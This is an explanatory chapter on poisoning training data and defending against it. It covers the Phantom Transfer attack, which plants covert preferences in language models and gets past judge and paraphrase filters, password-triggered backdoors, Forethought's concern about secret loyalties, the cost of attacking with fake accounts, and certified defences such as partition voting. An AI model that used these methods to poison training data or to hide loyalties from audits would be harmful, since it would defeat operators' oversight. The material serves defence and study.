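The university can reduce the loss by having staff check the messages that the screen flags. Reading 500 messages a week at 30 seconds each takes a little over four hours. Staff can then label the honest new mail carefully and return it to the training set, but they would still need to check the sender to catch the fraudster's perfect imitation of a grant message.

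### Text that looks clean to every filter

An operator training a language model can have another model read the training text and remove anything suspicious. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, designed an attack against this kind of screening. They instructed a "teacher" model to like a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", and every answer that a language-model judge rated as showing favourable feeling. Most readers would see nothing political in the remaining answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

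Other models trained on these answers still developed the preference. The main datasets were based on 52,000 standard questions, and the researchers measured the effect with 50 versions of "Name your favourite…". After training on 20,000 answers written to favour Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him 96% of the time, while a model trained on clean answers never did. The effect varied considerably, and the same model named Catholicism only 12% of the time after training on answers written to favour it.

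None of the 11 data-level defences tested consistently stopped the attack, including a judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked and a model that paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on labelled poison identified which of five datasets an answer came from only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The judge's failure is not very surprising, because the attackers had already used the same model to discard answers it flagged as suspicious. The paraphrasing result is stronger evidence because paraphrasing changed the text itself.

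The attacker usually supplied the whole fine-tuning set, which few contributors to a stream could do. Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding honest data should therefore weaken this attack, but not the rare-phrase backdoors described earlier. Tests on the finished models sometimes revealed a problem, though less reliably when the model showed the preference only after a password.

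### Controlling the source

If an example looks harmless, its origin may be the only useful evidence. NSA, CISA and partners' *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends recording where data come from and every later change to them in a signed, append-only ledger, so nobody can quietly rewrite an entry. Whoever revises the data signs the new version, and hashes reveal changes in storage or transmission.

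As with the city's air-quality sensors, data with a valid signature can still be false. The ledger is more useful after an attack, because the operator can use it to find everything else that the same source supplied. It can also make rollback more precise by showing which versions of the model trained on that data.

Limits on how much each contributor can submit, which Bursztein recommended for Gmail, directly target the share of training data that is poisoned, but an attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Suppose 2,000 honest users send 10,000 spam reports a week, with 1,800 of them sending two each and 200 sending 32 each. An attacker wants to supply 5% of the reports used for training.

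| Weekly limit per account | Honest reports used | False reports needed | Fake accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 527 | 1 |
| 5 | 4,600 | 243 | 49 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 211 | 106 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 106 | 106 |

Reducing the limit from two to one doesn't help, because it also halves the honest reports. Once the limit restricts everyone equally, the attacker needs 5% of the accounts, and a stricter limit can't raise that share. If accounts cost ten cents each, 106 of them cost $10.60.

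The operator then has to make accounts more expensive. Requiring a phone number that costs a dollar raises the total to $116.60. If the operator counts all accounts that share a payment card or phone number as one, the attacker has to buy more cards and numbers too. Requiring accounts to be at least 90 days old delays the first attack, but the attacker can reuse old accounts every week unless the operator finds and excludes them.

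Weighting reports by reputation also makes an attack harder. Suppose a new account's report counts for a tenth of a normal one until staff have confirmed 20 of its reports as correct. With a limit of one report a week per account, the attacker needs about 1,050 new accounts, or 106 that have earned full weight. Those 106 accounts must file 2,120 correct reports in all, which takes at least 20 weeks. But the attacker can earn full weight by correctly reporting obvious spam, then lie only about the messages that matter to the attack. The weighting also discounts reports from honest newcomers, who may be the first to see a new kind of spam.

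All these figures are shares of the total. The operator should also calculate shares separately for each kind of input, since an attacker needs far fewer false reports to poison a rare kind.

Delaying the use of new data gives people time to notice false examples, as with the proposal to hold back Wikipedia's snapshots. Delay works less well for private data that nobody reviews and for spam campaigns that change quickly. An operator can limit the harm from waiting by updating a temporary blocklist at once and adding new examples to the permanent training set later. Attackers can also target the blocklist with false reports, but its entries can expire without leaving any effect on the model.

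### Testing the new model before release

Some poison may get through even careful screening, so the operator should also test the trained model. Suppose a mail provider keeps 1,000 verified messages, half of them legitimate, and rejects any new filter that makes more than 10 additional errors on them. A dictionary attack that blocks 36% of legitimate mail would add about 180 errors and fail the test. A focused attack on a kind of mail that makes up 0.5% of messages would add only about five errors and pass. Separate limits for each kind of mail would reveal the focused attack if the set contains enough examples of each. A backdoor could still pass every limit, as it would pass most tests on ordinary inputs.

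If the provider compares each new filter only with last week's, an attacker can add nine errors a week and reach 90 in ten weeks without failing a test. Comparing the new filter with an older one as well would reveal the trend. Both comparisons depend on recent verified mail.

An attacker could also exploit the test by sending crude poison every week so that every new filter fails. The provider would then be left with an old filter while spam continues to change. To keep updating, the provider has to find out which data caused the failure. It could train several candidates, each leaving out one group of sources, and release the best one that passes. That multiplies the computation needed for training, and it may not work if the poison comes from every group.

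### What official guidance and law require

The *AI Data Security* sheet recommends that operators check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and that they not store suspicious data. It also says testing is necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and that feedback needs the same protection as other training data. A team that retrains several times a day would therefore have to automate most of its checks. CADE, a civil-society project, reports in its summary, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, that the sheet also warns about expired domains and timed edits to Wikipedia, and recommends hashes as a defence.

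The sheet is guidance, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some protection against poisoning a legal duty. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The article doesn't prescribe a particular screening method or set a maximum share of poisoned data.

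These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. The postponed rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Garrigues). The stand-alone category covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, so an ordinary spam filter would probably fall outside it.

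Some researchers want much stricter records for the most advanced models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which describes itself as a rough research note, focuses on secret loyalties, in which poisoning makes a model covertly serve one person or group. It says these attacks could be catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Its preferred plan combines tamper-proof records of all training data, audits of the finished model, and controls that stop anyone from replacing a deployed model with another. According to the note, leading companies probably do only the audits now.

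Forethought proposes testing such defences as a contest. One team settles on its filters and audits, and another tries to poison a model without being detected. The attackers gradually receive more powers, such as inserting large amounts of data or inspecting a partly trained model, until they succeed. The defenders then improve their methods and the contest starts again. Koh and colleagues found in 2018 that defences had been tested only against attacks that did not take them into account, and the contest would address this weakness. If attackers win by repeatedly testing poison against a filter, Forethought suggests restricting knowledge of how the filter works. This makes trial and error harder, but in a retraining loop the attacker may still learn what got through by observing the next model.

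## Training methods with proven limits on the damage

A certified defence, unlike the screens described so far, comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, such as 19 poisoned examples, can change a given prediction or push the error above a given level. The proof's value depends on whether real attackers stay within that limit.

### A limit for every learner

Some guarantees are impossible for any training method. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that requests examples one at a time. With a fixed probability, an attacker supplies the example instead and can choose anything at all. In the general case, no learner can guarantee an error below e once that probability, which is the poison share, reaches

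e/(1 + e).

For an error of 5%, the limit on the poisoned share of the training data is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. That is five poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. More data or computing power does not raise this limit.

The proof constructs two worlds that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose that in the first world, 5% of legitimate mail is job offers and the rest is office mail, while 5% of spam is prize notices and the rest is advertisements. In the second world, the job offers are spam and the prize notices are legitimate. The attacker supplies 4.76% of the examples under each label. In the first world they submit prize notices as "ham" and job offers as "spam", and in the second they do the reverse. The filter receives the same mixture in both:

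| Label | Office mail | Advertisements | Job offers | Prize notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | 90.48% | 0% | 4.76% | 4.76% |
| Spam | 0% | 90.48% | 4.76% | 4.76% |

No rule classifies job offers and prize notices correctly in both worlds. Whatever the filter does, its error is 5% or higher at least half the time in at least one of them.

This result assumes that the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of inputs. An operator who knows that the two classes lie far apart may be able to guarantee much more. The result also assumes that the learner is choosing among rules that can disagree in both directions, like the two rules here, as nearly any useful learner does. Kearns and Li allow an attacker with unlimited computing power who can see the learner's internal state, but the attacker in the proof hardly uses these powers and sends only the same two kinds of message. The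 attack does need false labels, so the proof doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

Below the limit, learning is possible but can require a lot of computation and many examples. If the learner chooses from a finite set of rules, the rule that best fits a large enough sample has an error below e as long as the poison share is under e/4, or 1.25% in this example. Finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to e/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the poison share and the limit. Cutting the gap from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies e/Δ² by 100.

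This limit doesn't apply to random label errors. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), researchers can modify many efficient learners to cope with labels that flip independently with a fixed probability below one half.

A learner that trains on only one class can tolerate a much smaller share of poisoned examples. For rules that require a combination of yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li show that this share is below e/(n − 1), where e is the allowed error and n is the number of features. With 101 features and an allowed error of 5%, the limit is 0.05%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a centroid detector, but it is a reason to be cautious about training only on "normal" data.

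### Bounding what a screen lets through

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated limits for particular datasets. The operator has n clean examples, and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones. A fixed screen removes everything outside a region F, and the learner trains on what is left. For any model θ, the average loss that an attacker can cause is at most about

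U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example in F).

The learner picks the model that best fits the clean and poisoned data together, so that model's total loss can't exceed θ's. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data can't exceed θ's total loss either. For example, if θ has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.5 on any example that passes the screen, then with 10% poison the learned model's average loss on clean data is at most 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.07.

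The operator finds the lowest such bound by repeatedly looking for the worst example that passes the screen and adjusting the model to it. These examples also make a strong attack. On the image data, the damage from this attack nearly reached the bound, so the bound was at most slightly too high.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a screen that was given the true average of each class. With 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack they tried raised the actual error above 4%. Kearns and Li's limit would rule out any general guarantee below 30% at this level of poison, so these lower bounds depend heavily on how well separated the classes are. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant, which gives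 the attacker many ways to create poison that passes the screen.

A real operator doesn't know the true averages. When the screen used averages calculated from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, because the attacker could shift those averages as well as the model. The screen still protected the digit classifier at 5% poison or less.

The guarantee covers only the average loss. A model that meets it can still misclassify one chosen message, or every input that contains a trigger. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the clean data, that the screen removes little useful data, and that the loss is convex, which excludes ordinary deep networks. Calculating it also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare screens at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

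### Splitting the data and voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for individual predictions that works with neural networks. The operator divides the training examples into k groups, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A hash of each example's content determines its group, so adding one example can't move any of the others. Each poisoned example therefore reaches only one model and can change at most one vote.

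Suppose 101 models vote 70 to 31 that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 19 poisoned examples, and each one reaches a different model and reverses its vote, the result is still 51 to 50. A twentieth could overturn it. In general, a lead of n₁ votes to n₂ withstands

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

additions or removals, or sometimes one fewer if ties go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it can remove the example from one group and add it to another. The 70-to-31 vote is therefore safe from nine altered examples.

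The operator can calculate the guarantee from the votes without knowing which examples, if any, are poisoned. If the winning answer leads by enough votes, clean data would have given the same answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

The table shows how many changes the method could withstand while at least half the test images remained both correctly classified and certified.

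| Data | What the attacker can do | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

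On CIFAR-10, the strongest guarantee against added images covers nine in a training set of 50,000, or 0.018%. Training with this guarantee gives much lower accuracy than ordinary training, which reached 93% to 95% in the experiments described earlier, though with different networks. Using more models makes larger leads possible but leaves each model with less data, and with 250 models the loss of data had the greater effect.

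Even a unanimous vote of k models withstands only about k/2 changes to the training data. If each model trains on m examples, the vote can withstand a poisoned share of at most 1/(2m). To guarantee a prediction when 5% of the data is poisoned, the operator would need models that agree unanimously after training on ten examples each.

The results for changed labels are better because Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the images and divided only the labels among the models. A special version for handwritten 1s and 7s withstood 5,952 false labels out of 13,007 with 95.5% accuracy. The guarantee holds only if the images are trustworthy, so it does not cover Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning, which poisons the unlabelled images.

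Later work has tightened these guarantees:

- *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models, which gives each model more data.
- *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. If every model in the 70-to-31 vote could withstand two, an attacker would need 60 false labels instead of 20. With robust models, a few groups gave stronger guarantees than very many, but the exact calculation applies only to very wide networks and to changed labels.
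- *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poison on the training of a single model. Its certificates are never wrong, but it may fail to certify a prediction that is in fact safe. The method could be combined with voting.

There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting among models that learn from as few examples as possible is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true.

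### Limiting the time instead of the number

In a data stream, an attacker can easily exceed a fixed limit on the number of poisoned examples. Someone who supplies 5% of 10,000 weekly messages sends 500 a week, ten times what a unanimous vote of 101 models can withstand. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) limits the attacker's time instead and allows any number of poisoned examples. It measures that time by earliness, which is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration, which is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

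Their defence trains one new model in each period, on data from the latest n periods, and takes a vote among the latest k models. Suppose a news site uses 24 monthly models, each trained on a single month of headlines. Twenty of them classify a headline as "politics", and four of the older ones classify it as "world news". An attacker who started seven months ago can have affected only the latest seven models. The other 17 favour "politics" by 13 to 4, so even if all seven switched to "world news", "politics" would still win by 13 to 11. This is true however many headlines the attacker submitted.

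If a model is retrained every period on the latest n periods of data, an attack that lasted τ periods can affect at most τ + n − 1 consecutive models. With monthly retraining, using 12 months of data instead of one therefore lets a one-month attack affect up to 12 models instead of one.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, simulating monthly retraining. Each model was a small classifier on top of a fixed language network. With 24 one-month models, they could certify a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly, although the baseline was only 54% across 41 categories. The method requires little extra training, since an operator who already retrains every month can keep the old models.

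The guarantee depends on accurate timestamps. An attacker who could backdate examples could put poison from a single day into all 24 months. The date when the operator first stored the content is therefore stronger evidence than a publication date on someone else's website. The danger is greatest when an operator first builds the 24 models from a list of old web addresses. If the operator relied on the list's dates, new images on an expired domain would enter the models for earlier years.

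Old votes also slow adaptation to honest change. For the "world news" category, a model trained on the latest month was 59% accurate, while one trained on the latest 12 months was 26% accurate. For "travel", more history helped, raising accuracy from 52% to 62%. The problem is worst for new kinds of input. If a university filters spam by a vote among 24 monthly filters, and all the older ones block a new foundation's grant messages, the messages remain blocked for about a year even if every newer filter accepts them. Messages from a fraudster imitating the foundation would be blocked for just as long, but after that the vote offers no protection.

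### Attackers who adapt as the model learns

The methods described so far treat the poisoned data as fixed before training. Bose and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that the adaptive attacker described earlier can do to a model that updates after every example. The attacker has a fixed chance ε of supplying each example.

The certificate uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. Let θ be the current model, θ′ the next one, z the attacker's example and ℓ(θ) the damage. The long-run average damage is at most

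max over θ and z of { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }.

Suppose this quantity never exceeds C. Over many steps, the changes in λ cancel except at the beginning and end, so the average damage can't exceed C, whatever the attacker does. Any λ gives a valid bound, and the operator looks for one that makes the bound small.

A moving average is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the honest values have mean 0 and variance σ², let the attacker's values lie within r of that mean, and let the learning rate be η. If the damage is θ², choosing λ(θ) = θ²/η gives the bound

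(1 − η)(εr)² + η[εr² + (1 − ε)σ²].

If 5% of the data is poisoned and honest values are spread evenly between −r and r, the root-mean-square shift is at most 0.054r at a learning rate of 1/1,000 and 0.078r at 1/100. The first figure is close to Kloft and Laskov's limit of 0.053r for the average shift of a moving centre. The second is higher because a higher learning rate gives each new value more weight, which makes the model fluctuate more.

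Bose and colleagues derived certificates for mean estimation and for linear classifiers, and used them to choose settings such as the learning rate. When 1% to 5% of the image data was poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit. They also tested a simple reward model for helpfulness and found that poorly chosen settings left it vulnerable.

Bose and colleagues' proof assumes that the honest data always come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover drift. The operator also has to know that distribution to calculate the bound. To avoid needing it, they chose settings on related tasks, such as telling 4s from 9s, before testing them on 1s and 7s. The bound applies to a long-run average, so the model can still be badly wrong at any given moment.

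*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) covers learners that train on a sequence of tasks while penalising large changes to the model. With a defence that checks each task against another, the learner still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. An attacker who poisons 100 of the first 10,000 tasks and 1,000 of the first million could meet this condition, but one who poisons 5% of tasks indefinitely does not.

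### An unchanged answer can still be wrong

Voting certificates remain valid under drift because they make no assumption about future inputs. But they only prove that poison didn't change the answer. If all 101 models learned to detect spam from last year's data, they may all give the same wrong label, and a unanimous vote produces the strongest certificate.

Weak labels cause a different problem, because a certificate counts changed examples and an attacker may be able to change many of them with one action. If a vendor's false verdict spreads to 500 files, it changes 500 labels, which may reach every model. An operator can partly solve this by grouping the data by source, so that all the labels from one vendor or one user go to the same model. The certificate then counts corrupt sources instead of corrupt examples. Vendors that copy each other have to share a group, and an attacker with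 20 fake accounts still counts as 20 sources.

Pseudo-labels can invalidate the guarantee. If the current ensemble labels next month's data, poison that arrived in one month also affects data from later months, so its real duration is longer than the timestamps indicate. The operator can restore the guarantee by letting each model label data only for its own successor, but then the models no longer correct each other's errors.

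### Preference votes and language models

Researchers have recently begun to prove limits for preference tuning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can reverse up to K rankings of paired answers in a simplified version of the tuning method DPO. Reversing a ranking changes that pair's gradient by a vector of length β‖ψ‖, where β is the method's scaling constant and ψ is the difference between the two answers' features. This vector doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, so the attacker has to find a set of such vectors that adds up to the change they want. If each vector is at most 2 units long and the attacker needs a change of length 50, 24 reversals can't be enough. The paper proves two conditions under which no attack with K reversals can succeed, but only for this simplified model and with fixed features.

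*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the same property to build defences that reduce the influence of the pairs whose reversal would have the most effect. Removing those pairs helps most when the attacker has concentrated on them. Reducing their weight gives a smoother tradeoff between robustness and what the model retains. Adding a penalty limits the attacker's effect but biases the result when there is no attack.

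*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a limit on poisoning for a method that adjusts an already trained language model using rounds of user preferences. To have a significant effect, an attacker must control a number of preferences per round that grows with the square root of the number of users. If the number of users rises from 10,000 to a million, the attacker needs ten times as many preferences, though they make up a tenth of the previous share of the total.

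Generated text is harder to certify than a single label because many different answers can be acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore adds a guarantee that poison can't cause a particular harmful change. The paper presents this as more useful for security than a guarantee that the output can't change at all. Its certificates are much stronger for fine-tuning on example answers than for direct preference optimization (DPO). Fine-tuning only part of the model makes the method much faster but weakens the guarantee.

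Applying the voting method to pretraining looks impractical. Guaranteeing an answer against the 250 poisoned documents of the 2025 study would take about 501 models that all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for that study's largest model among them would give each about 520 million, less than a tenth of what any model in the study received. Voting is more feasible for fine-tuning, which uses smaller datasets and less computation. But if all the models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in it can affect every vote, and the certificate for the fine-tuning data doesn't cover that backdoor.
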